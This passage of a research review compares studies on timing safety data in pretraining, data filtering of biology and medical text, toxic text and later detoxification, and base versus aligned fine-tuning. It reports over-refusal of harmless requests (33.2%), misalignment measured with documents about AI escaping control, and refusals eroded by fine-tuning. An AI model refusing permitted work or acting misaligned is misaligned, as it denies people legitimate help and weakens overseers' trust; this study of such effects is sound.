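The later the documents were added to training, the more strongly they affected the model before post-training. After post-training, the model trained on examples of good behaviour throughout was the least misaligned, but the one trained on them only at the very end was only slightly worse. The order was the same on 1,503 further questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. For this kind of value, a developer could get most of the benefit without starting early.

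Post-training made all three models trained on good examples somewhat more misaligned. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which were about AI systems escaping control, and the post-training safety data, which was mostly about people misusing AI. The model that saw bad behaviour throughout ended up less misaligned than the one with no added documents. Early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to target in post-training, which would mean that a disposition present from the start of pretraining was not especially hard to change.

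### Where the capability loss comes from

Adding good examples throughout training lowered the capability average by 4 points. About two thirds of the loss came from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Tice and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the creators of the main web corpus had tuned it to do well on several of these tests, so any added text might lower the scores. Second, the models given good examples throughout saw the web text in a different order from the baseline. The late versions shared the baseline's pretraining checkpoint, so the order of their earlier data could not have caused any difference.

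If good values restricted the network, documents about well-behaved AI should harm its skills more than documents about badly behaved AI. On PIQA, the two kinds of document had almost the same effect, with scores of 55% and 54% when they were included throughout pretraining and identical scores for each late insertion. The loss on this test therefore seems to come from the extra documents rather than the values in them. On ARC-Easy, the good examples did more damage, with a score of 74% against 80% for the bad examples.

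Another comparison suggests that neither drop in score is a reliable effect. The researchers also added the good examples throughout pretraining on a corpus with most discussion of AI removed. That model scored 84% on ARC-Easy and 66% on PIQA, about the same as the baseline. If a permanent conflict between good values and physical common sense had caused the PIQA drop, this model should have shown it too.

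Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, did depend on the documents' content. The baseline scored 53%, the two models with late good examples scored 47%, and the corresponding models with bad examples scored 53% and 52%. When the corpus had no AI discussion, however, both models with late good examples scored 52%. An interaction between the good examples and the AI discussion could explain this difference, but so could variation between runs.

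### A small gain in one study and a small loss in the other

Sam and colleagues found that starting safety data early was neutral or mildly helpful, while Tice and colleagues found a small drop in performance that was largest when the documents were included throughout pretraining. The kind of data may explain part of this difference. Rephrased web passages still contain history, science and other facts, so a model can learn general knowledge and values from the same text. The documents about AI contain little that would help with a question about physics or household objects. But if they displace no other data and make up only 1% of the tokens, their lack of general knowledge seems unlikely to explain an 11-point drop on ARC-Easy.

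The studies also used different controls. Sam and colleagues compared early safety data with text that had the harmful passages removed, while Tice and colleagues compared their documents with ordinary web text. A method can look better against cleaned text if the cleaning removed something useful. There is little sign of this in Maini and colleagues' capability scores, which averaged 42.8% for models trained on raw text and 42.7% for models trained on the safest text.

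The format of the tests is a more likely explanation. PIQA has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The 6.9-billion-parameter baseline scored 66%, while Sam and colleagues' much smaller models scored 75% to 77%. The larger model probably doesn't have less knowledge of physical objects, so the test format may have lowered its score. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tested ARC-Easy and PIQA without the usual chat formatting because that formatting can distort comparisons between models. Those two tests showed the largest losses in the Tice experiments. If Tice and colleagues used chat formatting, some of the loss may come from how their models handled it.

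Chance could explain much of the rest. On GSM8K, adding the full set of interventions to safe text lowered the score by 1.0 point in Maini and colleagues' experiment and raised it by 2.5 points in Sam and colleagues'. The two experiments made nearly the same comparison, and all the scores were below 8%. A difference of 1 or 2 points in an average from single runs is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The 11-point losses are too large to attribute to chance, but they disappeared when the background text changed.

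### The same value text, early or late

Both main studies gave more value data to the models that started earlier. Minder and colleagues avoided this by giving their models the same value text at different times. They inserted first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. In each reflection, an imagined assistant comments on the passage according to a written set of principles. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

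The researchers included the reflections throughout pretraining for one 3-billion-parameter model and only in midtraining for another. For the second model, they repeated the annotated documents in midtraining but trained it to predict only the reflections, so the two models learned from the same set of tokens in a different order. A third model was trained on the reflections in both stages, and a fourth was never trained on them. All four then received the same SFT on conversations that matched the style of the reflections.

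General skills were broadly similar across the models, both before and after SFT. The models that received reflections in midtraining scored slightly lower at this size, but not in a smaller experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens. The researchers suggest that the drop came from either chance or competition for the network's limited capacity. It appeared with late value data, whereas Tice and colleagues found the largest drop when the data ran throughout training. This makes it less likely that early timing itself causes a loss.

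Timing did affect the values. After SFT, the early model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late one. In the smaller experiment, the difference was about 4 points. The late model resisted attempts to make it comply with harmful requests at least as well as the early one, so a developer who cared only about refusals would have little reason to add safety data early.

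The benefits of an early start mostly appeared after SFT. Just before SFT, the early model chose the answer that followed the principles 52.1% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the model without reflections, a difference small enough to be chance. After SFT, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. The two stages used different prompts, so only the gaps between the models are comparable. Two models that look alike after pretraining can therefore respond differently to the same later training. Here the early data helped the models learn compatible values, but the same hidden difference could in principle hinder some other kind of learning.

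Minder and colleagues also tested the finished model from Maini and colleagues and found that it refused 33.2% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests. When they applied their own SFT to its base model instead, the rate fell to 17.3%, similar to that of their own models. Much of the over-refusal evidently came from post-training, or was at least easy for post-training to remove, so early safety data had not made that part permanent.

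Other recent work offers ways to design a better control. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also proposes inserting safety reflections at regular intervals in pretraining text. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the base model writes documents about safety and about ordinary tasks, using the same structure for both, and then trains on them before post-training. The ordinary documents alone would work well as the neutral stage, since the same model wrote both kinds and their quality should differ little, but nobody has yet used them this way.

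### How long the values last

Tice and colleagues continued training their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. The models stayed about as misaligned as they had been at the end of post-training. Unlike the models Ji and colleagues studied, they did not drift back to their level at the end of pretraining, at least with this kind of training.

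In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, the values were less stable. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models followed the principles less well and chose risky options more often, though those with early reflections still did better than the others. The models complied with between 20% and 60% of plain harmful requests, up from about 2%. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought compliance back to its earlier level. Starting the reflections early did not clearly protect against the loss of refusals, which suggests that refusals and broader moral preferences can respond differently to the same training.

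A small amount of contrary data can also override values from midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models with up to 110 billion parameters, far larger than those in the timing experiments. They trained one on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also made the most profit. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing only 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

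The model could still describe and endorse the charter in conversation, so it had not forgotten the rules. It had learned a competing preference from a handful of examples despite its earlier training. This is evidence that earlier values do not rigidly restrict later learning, although the model was learning to choose between two policies rather than learning difficult new material. The values were also introduced after ordinary pretraining, and values taught from the first token might be harder to override.

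Baines and colleagues note that there is little public evidence on how well alignment midtraining works, and that their methods may differ from those the leading AI companies currently use. They cite Kutasov and colleagues (2026), who found that some effects of such training survived both SFT and RL. Public experiments at this scale have varied the amount of value data but have not compared introducing it early with introducing it late.

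### Later training without a test of learning

Sam and colleagues came close to directly testing whether early values limit later learning when they fine-tuned four models with different training histories on GSM8K, giving each one pass through the same mathematics problems. But they report only how safe the models were afterwards, not how many problems they could solve, so readers can't compare how much each model improved. The GSM8K scores they do give, between 4.9% and 7.4%, come from the general capability tests, not from the fine-tuned models.

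The other studies also lack this measurement. Maini and colleagues used GSM8K fine-tuning only to test safety. Tice and colleagues trained on Python and reported misalignment, and Minder and colleagues trained on chemistry and reported values and refusals. These researchers wanted to know whether later training would damage the values, so they had no particular need to check whether the values slowed that training.

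Post-training provides some indirect evidence, because it teaches models new skills after they have seen the value data. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a length limit, and models acquire most of this skill in post-training. The Tice baseline scored 62%, and the three models with good examples scored 62%, 62% and 61%. If early values had made the models generally worse at learning, their scores would probably have been lower than the baseline's.

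The mathematics results are less reassuring. The SFT data included about 270,000 mathematics examples, so a model's GSM8K score after post-training partly reflects what it learned at that stage. The baseline scored 35%, and the model with good examples throughout scored 30%. On the corpus without AI discussion, the scores were 35% and 24%. Inserting examples late caused no comparable loss, and the model with bad examples throughout scored 37%. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so chance variation in the questions alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points.

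This gap is the closest these experiments come to evidence that good values taught throughout pretraining weaken later learning, but it rests on two models. Their other scores also moved inconsistently, and differences between pretraining runs could be responsible. Tice and colleagues do not report GSM8K scores from before post-training, so the two models may have started behind rather than learned less. They have released their models, and testing the base versions on the same problems would show how much of the gap existed before post-training. Minder and colleagues have also released their models and pretraining checkpoints, so other researchers could repeat the chemistry training and test the models on chemistry before, during and after it.

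## Pretraining experiments that leave harmful material out

Data filtering removes text on a chosen subject before pretraining begins. It adds no rules or examples of refusal, so if the model later learns the subject slowly, the cause is missing background knowledge rather than a value that interferes with learning. These experiments still help answer the question about values because, unlike the studies of early safety data, several of them measured how much later training a model needed to learn something.

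### A model without dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining. A looser version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in midtraining, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once so that training was equally long for all the models.

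The biology test consists of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model never sees the options side by side. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

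| Training text | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Looser filter in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |

With the options hidden, both filtered models scored close to chance. Their general scores hardly changed, apart from an unexplained gain on LAMBADA.

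O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers. Two passes through the collection came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that other ways of fine-tuning might recover more of the missing knowledge.

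Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but the same articles quickly undid a safeguard that had suppressed biology knowledge in an unfiltered model. This suggests that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, not just suppressed. The filtered models could still use biology supplied in the prompt, though they were slow to store it in their parameters. They did well on a set of 1,000 questions when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer.

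An early choice about training text can therefore make a model take longer to reach a given level in one domain later, partly because it starts lower. The model doesn't necessarily learn less from each new example.

### Documents or single tokens

A filter that drops whole documents can discard harmless text and miss harmful passages in the documents it keeps. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in a web corpus, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Medical passages also appeared in documents about other subjects, and only about 23% of all documents contained no medical passages.

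They therefore also filtered individual tokens in two ways. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also skips this training, and it replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

To compare the methods, they trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as each filtered model. At the largest size, it would need about a thirtieth of the filtered model's computation to match document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth to match token filtering. Both effects grew with model size. Scores on subjects far from medicine did not noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

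In models with up to 521 million parameters, starting the token filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective than starting it at the beginning. Models evidently retain what they learn from early text long after that kind of text is removed.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical articles until they predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did before fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed roughly nine times as many fine-tuning tokens as the one with document filtering. The gap in medical knowledge between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, but larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to close it.

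### The cost of relearning

In absolute terms, a filtered model can need very little training to catch up. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test and counted the tokens of medical articles that each model needed to do so. The last column shows their own method, which adds active suppression to document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
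|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

The filter removed about 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the corpus, and a hundred thousand tokens is only about the length of a novel. The model can't have relearned all the missing medicine from so little text. The test measures how well the model predicts medical articles, and it can get better at that by learning their style and common vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked for particular facts, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

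The suppression method is closer to value training than filtering is, because it pushes the model away from something. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents, which adjusts the parameters to make that text less likely. In the largest model, relearning then took about 20 times as much training as it did after document filtering alone, while the model became only slightly worse at predicting general text. Pretraining can therefore make a subject harder to learn than leaving out the material would.

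Suppression did not have to start early to have this effect. In the 521-million-parameter model, it multiplied the number of tokens needed for relearning by 13.5 when it began at the start of pretraining and by 16 when it began 60% of the way through. Starting early did less damage to related subjects. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. Even the largest number of tokens needed for relearning, 2.09 million, was just 0.01% of that model's pretraining.

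O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they tried to reinforce a gap in the models' knowledge by adding documents with deliberately false biology to midtraining. This seemed to slow relearning slightly but often raised the models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Why a missing skill comes back quickly

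Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on ordinary text and one on text with 97% of the material about the programming language Rust filtered out. They then continued training both models on the ordinary text. The filtered model closed half the gap between the two in predicting Rust terms. This took 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

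They also asked both models to write 212 short Rust functions and counted how often the code compiled. The last row is calculated from their figures.

| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 45% | 18% |
| After it | 41% | 37% |
| Gain | −4 points | +19 points |

The filtered model gained 23 points more than the unfiltered model. It was no worse at learning, although it still finished slightly behind. It had more left to learn from the same text, while the unfiltered model had already learned most of what it could about Rust from that text.

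A model also learns part of a missing skill from the rest of its training text. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check. When these models were shown a first check, they ranked the player's move highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. The main weakness of the models trained without checks was that they gave much of their probability to moves that ignored the check.

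For this chess skill, a simple formula relates a model with missing examples to a fully trained one that predicts everything else equally well:

odds with missing examples = odds with all examples × (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

The odds are the model's odds of replying legally to a check, f is the share of the skill's examples included in training, and τ measures how much the other training data helps. As the chess models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.014, so for a model with no examples (f = 0), the factor on the right fell from 0.13 to 0.014. This model fell further behind the fully trained one because the fully trained model improved much faster at replying to checks. The formula also worked for a 7-billion-parameter model with missing examples of national capitals, but it needed extra fitted parameters for most of the other skills tested.

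As models improved, they needed fewer tokens to learn what had been left out of their training. Marosi and Antal trained 7-billion-parameter models without training them to predict the names of capitals, then added this training from six checkpoints. From the first three, the models never reached the target accuracy. From the last three, one run needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens required when training from scratch, and a second run needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%.

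To check whether the final checkpoint was simply better at learning in general, the researchers also taught it a scrambled list that matched countries with the wrong capitals. This took 12 times as many tokens as the true list, compared with only 1.3 times as many for a model trained from scratch. The models had evidently picked up much of what they needed to learn the true capitals, even without practising the answers.

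These results make the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found look less permanent. As Marosi and Antal point out, 300 million tokens is only 0.055% of the filtered biology models' pretraining, while the Rust model's extra training was up to 13% of its original training. The biology models might also have caught up with longer training, though this would require finding enough suitable text.

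### Learning in other subjects

If filtering damaged a network's general ability to learn, a model trained without dangerous biology material should also learn subjects such as law or programming more slowly. O'Brien and colleagues mostly report scores in other subjects at a single point, which don't measure how quickly a model learns. They made one small comparison of scores before and after further training. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on about 36 million tokens of multiple-choice questions to test whether the filtered model was just unfamiliar with the format. The differences in gain are calculated from their scores.

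| Test | Unfiltered, before and after | Filtered, before and after | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown | 43.6%, 45.6% | 33.9%, 35.8% | −0.1 |
| MMLU | 45.7%, 43.6% | 44.7%, 41.6% | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 76.6%, 75.7% | 76.7%, 76.2% | +0.4 |
| LAMBADA | 51.9%, 61.6% | 54.1%, 61.7% | −2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.2%, 55.7% | 55.8%, 55.7% | −0.6 |

Most of the differences are slightly negative, but they are weak evidence of slower learning. On LAMBADA, the filtered model gained less only because it started higher, and both models finished at almost the same score. The unfiltered model's starting score on LAMBADA is nearly 5 points higher here than in the main comparison, so a difference of 1 or 2 points means little. The fine-tuning also taught a question format rather than a new subject.

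Removing material is more likely to harm a model's performance in neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi found that removing medical documents also made their models worse at biology questions, with a drop about a quarter to a third as large as the drop on medical questions. They did not then train the models in biology, so it is unclear whether the removal would slow later learning in that subject.

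### Toxic text and later value training

Removing harmful examples from pretraining data can make values harder to teach. Developers have long filtered out toxic text. Longpre and colleagues (2023) found that this made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how filtering affects post-training.

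Researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, so that toxic text made up 0% to 25% of the total. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

Li and colleagues suspected that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity poorly. A network stores many concepts as directions in its internal activity, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. In a toy network, they found that a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped more with other patterns, and that the overlap shrank as they added examples of it. If toxicity overlaps with harmless concepts, suppressing toxicity will also disturb those concepts.

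Researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head in the language models. Average accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher in the model with 25% toxic text in its training data than in the one with none. More of its heads also reached high accuracy, which mattered more for what followed.

They then tried to make the models less toxic with SFT, DPO and steering. Steering shifts the activity of selected heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. The scores below measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how toxic the models' continuations were on one set of prompts.

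| | No toxic text in pretraining | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| With weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| With strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had seen toxic text started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every method. DPO lowered its toxicity score by 22 points, compared with 2.5 points for the clean model. So leaving out toxic text weakened later value learning, at least for this value. The benefit levelled off at about 10% to 15% toxic text, and toxicity began to rise again above that.

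The correction generally did not weaken other abilities. With weak steering, the model trained on toxic text was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. However, strong steering harmed its predictions more than the clean model's.

Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models given toxic text also trained on more text overall, and all of the extra text was informal forum posts. They did not train a comparison model on the same number of harmless posts, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the toxicity itself. The extra text did not make the model better at predicting ordinary text, so general improvement probably does not explain the benefit.

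### When a gap helps and when it hinders

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests. A specialised fact appears in few documents, and without them the model can't easily work it out. Abuse requires no rare facts, so a model can produce it from ordinary words even if it has seen few examples. They tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained without toxic and other harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

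Two results from the timing experiments fit this distinction. The model that Sam and colleagues trained only on cleaned text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining left a model less misaligned after post-training than adding none.

But missing knowledge doesn't always make a related value harder to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

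Rathi and Radford argue that after token removal, the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic remarks mostly consist of familiar words, so to recognise them the model must have seen how people use those words to hurt someone. This would explain why removing medical text helped with refusals while removing toxic text made detoxification harder.

The advantage disappears when a value depends on distinctions within the missing subject. In a test on small models, the models trained with token filtering were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology text from infectious disease text. A developer who removed all virology from the training data could probably still teach a model to refuse every question about viruses, but it would be harder to teach it to explain how vaccines work while refusing the few dangerous questions.

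Leaving toxic text in may also do little damage to large models' general ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large models tolerate low-quality text well and can even learn from it. The paper didn't study harmful text, so it can't show how that text affects a model's values.

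## Comparing base models with their aligned versions

Many developers release both a base and an aligned version of a language model, with the aligned one usually labelled "instruct". Anyone can download both, give them the same further training and compare what they learn. This is much cheaper than pretraining new models, and researchers who do it usually report how skilled the models are afterwards, which the pretraining studies left out. However, the two versions differ in everything that post-training teaches, and values are only a small part of that.

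### Training the base model instead

In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that further training often does little for aligned models and sometimes makes them worse. They trained a range of aligned models for one pass on 2,000 high-quality examples from a large public collection of instructions. They then ran 19 tests: 7 in mathematics, 3 in programming and 9 in knowledge and reasoning.

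They suspected that an aligned model's training in following instructions interferes with new learning, and that a base model would learn more from the same examples. A base model is a poor assistant, though, so they wanted to move what it had learned into the aligned model. This is feasible because the two have almost the same parameters. Wu and colleagues measure the gap as:

σ = Σ|W_B − W_I| / (Σ|W_B| + Σ|W_I|)

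W_B and W_I are the parameters of the base and aligned models. σ is 0 if the two sets of parameters are identical and can't exceed 1. If a parameter was 0.500 in the base model and 0.516 in the aligned one, σ would be about 0.016, which is the average for Llama-3.1-8B. σ was below 0.05 for every pair of models measured, and smaller for larger models.

The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the new examples.
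2. Subtract its old parameters from its new ones, which leaves only the change.
3. Add this change to the aligned model's parameters without training that model at all.

The table gives average scores for the aligned models.

| Model | Untouched | Trained directly | Change added from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
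| Qwen-3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
| Falcon3-10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |

The indirect route did better than direct training for 11 of the 13 models tested. The exceptions were Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B, the two routes nearly tied.

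Each average combines two training methods, which hides how heavily the loss depends on the method used. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Direct training lowered Qwen-3-4B's score by 4.0 points with LoRA but by only 0.6 with full fine-tuning. For Gemma-3-4B, full fine-tuning did more harm, cutting the mathematics average from 54.0 to 35.3.

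Some of the gains also depend on very few questions. With full fine-tuning, the indirect route raised Qwen-3-14B's mathematics average by 3.1 points. About 2.9 of those came from one competition with 30 problems, where the score rose from 20% to 40%.

### Failing to learn or losing old skills

Several of these models got worse at the subject they were trained on, whereas an aligned model that resisted new learning would have stayed at roughly the same level. After LoRA training on 2,000 programming examples, Llama-3.1-8B's programming average fell from 50.9 to 41.5. Direct training did more harm when Wu and colleagues gave LoRA more parameters to train in Llama-3.2-1B. Both results are what one would expect if training was overwriting useful skills.

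The damage was especially clear in Qwen3-8B, which can answer immediately or reason at length first. When reasoning first, the directly trained version solved far fewer problems than the untouched version, with a gap of more than 30% regardless of the number of attempts. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the aligned model is less receptive to new knowledge. But the model could reason well before the training and not afterwards, so forgetting is the simpler explanation.

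Wu and colleagues also compared training in the two versions of Qwen3-8B. At the start, the aligned model's loss on the new examples was 22.6% higher than the base model's. Its gradient, which measures how strongly the examples push on the parameters, was 3.25 times as large. That gradient shrank quickly and was about equal to the base model's after 61 steps, but the aligned model's loss was still 2.4% higher. They conclude that the habit of following instructions resists the new data and that the aligned model soon settles into a rigid state.

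The same numbers could also mean that the aligned model learned more than the base model. Its loss must have fallen further for the gap between them to shrink from 22.6% to 2.4%, although it also had more to learn. Its higher starting loss may just mean that the examples were written in a style unlike its own.

Aligned models can also learn a great deal when a task is unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 questions about charts to train models that accept images. Direct training raised the aligned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B's score from 22.1% to 74.4%, slightly more than the indirect route did. Part of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, but the gain is hard to explain if aligned models are generally unable to learn.

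Most of these experiments don't report the base model's scores before and after training, which are needed to calculate the difference in gain. One exception trained the base and aligned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 1,000 examples of medical reasoning and tested them on five sets of medical questions. The base model's average rose from 29.5% to 30.1%, while the aligned model's fell from 32.2% to 31.4%. The difference in gain is −1.4 points, but several scores were close to chance, and most of the base model's improvement came from a single test.

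Adding the base model's change to the aligned model raised the aligned model's average by 2.7 points, although the same change raised the base model's own average by only 0.6. The aligned model may be better at using what the base model learned. Or much of the benefit may be unrelated to medical knowledge, in which case the indirect route's success is weak evidence of which model learned more medicine.

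### Writing instructions for everyday tasks

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested the base and aligned versions of three models before and after the same training. They extracted 351,000 step-by-step procedures from web pages, on subjects from cooking to selling a share of an apartment. A model receives a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps, and writes the procedure. A separate 8-billion-parameter model judges whether the procedure contains a critical failure, such as omitting a step needed for success. Its judgments matched the majority of human annotators 80.5% of the time. The score is the share of 7,000 procedures without such a failure.

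The training consisted of one pass of SFT on 100,000 other procedures. The last column is calculated from their scores.

| Model | Base, before and after | Aligned, before and after | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0, 33.1 | 29.7, 28.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5, 35.2 | 35.3, 32.5 | −2.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 24.9, 26.1 | 30.2, 22.1 | −9.4 |

The aligned model did worse in every pair. The two Qwen3-8B models started at almost the same score, so a ceiling effect can't explain why the aligned one did worse. The aligned OLMo model started 5 points ahead of its base model and finished 4 points behind.

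Chang and colleagues suggest that the training objective didn't match the test. SFT teaches a model to reproduce one particular text for each goal, while the judge accepts any procedure that would work. An aligned model that already writes procedures well may lose that skill by imitating web pages.

The length measurements fit this explanation. The judge tended to favour longer answers. For the aligned OLMo model, each extra percentage point of length, relative to the original procedure, multiplied the odds of passing by about 1.012. Fine-tuning shortened its answers from 102 tokens to 74, a drop of about 28% of the average original length. If this relation is causal, the shortening would lower the score from 30.2 to about 24, which is most of the fall. The base model's answers shrank less, from 97 tokens to 88. This doesn't prove that length caused the loss, since shorter answers may also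 leave out necessary details, but it suggests that much of the loss reflects a change in writing style.

Post-trained models could still improve at the task when the training objective matched it better. Three such models gained 10 to 13 points when Chang and colleagues used RL to reward procedures without critical failures. The researchers controlled answer length during training, and other judges also found improvements.

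### Training programming models from both versions

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, compared the two starting points on programming tasks, using five pairs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, they had a model write several solutions to each task, ran the code and kept one solution that worked and one that failed. They first trained the models to imitate the working solutions (SFT), then applied preference optimisation with either DPO or a related method, BoNBoN.

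Sivapiran and Uddin report that base models improved by an average of 28.8% on tests of whether code works, compared with 4.9% for aligned models. These percentages are relative to the starting scores, so they exaggerate the gains of weak models. For example, the base version of CodeLlama-7B improved by 75% on a test of code quality, but only from 0.48 to 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 10.

Differences in percentage points are more informative. This table is calculated from the scores for DPO. MBPP and HumanEval are collections of short programming problems. Another language model rated code quality out of 10.

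| Model | MBPP, base | MBPP, aligned | Difference in gain, MBPP | Difference in gain, HumanEval | Difference in gain, code quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0, 69.0 | 64.6, 63.0 | −7.6 | −20.7 | +1.11 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6, 60.8 | 54.8, 53.7 | −6.3 | −0.6 | −0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 75.9, 73.3 | 79.9, 81.0 | +3.7 | −1.8 | −0.16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 71.2, 72.5 | 75.7, 74.9 | −2.1 | +3.6 | −0.20 |
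| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.9, 57.9 | 62.2, 63.0 | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.02 |

The MBPP results for Llama-3-8B and CodeLlama-7B are the best evidence here that aligned models learn less. In both pairs, the two versions started within 2 points of each other, and the base model finished at least 6 points ahead. The other three families show no consistent pattern on MBPP or HumanEval. Most of the HumanEval differences amount to a few problems, since the benchmark has only 164, but the 20.7-point difference for Llama-3-8B is too large to dismiss.

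On code quality, however, the aligned Llama-3-8B learned more than its base model. Its rating rose from 5.42 to 6.53, while the base model stayed at 0.03. With a rating that low, the base model can barely do the test, so comparing their gains is unfair to it. Still, the aligned model learned something from this kind of training, even though it got worse at MBPP.

Sivapiran and Uddin explain their results through the stability–plasticity dilemma, an idea from research on learning in brains and machines. A system that changes easily learns quickly but forgets quickly, while a more stable one keeps its skills but learns less. On this account, base models are plastic and aligned ones are stable. The aligned Llama model doesn't fit this well. A stable model should have kept its MBPP score, but the SFT stage lowered it from 64.6% to 60.1%, and DPO then raised it to 63.0%.

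### Why an aligned model might gain less

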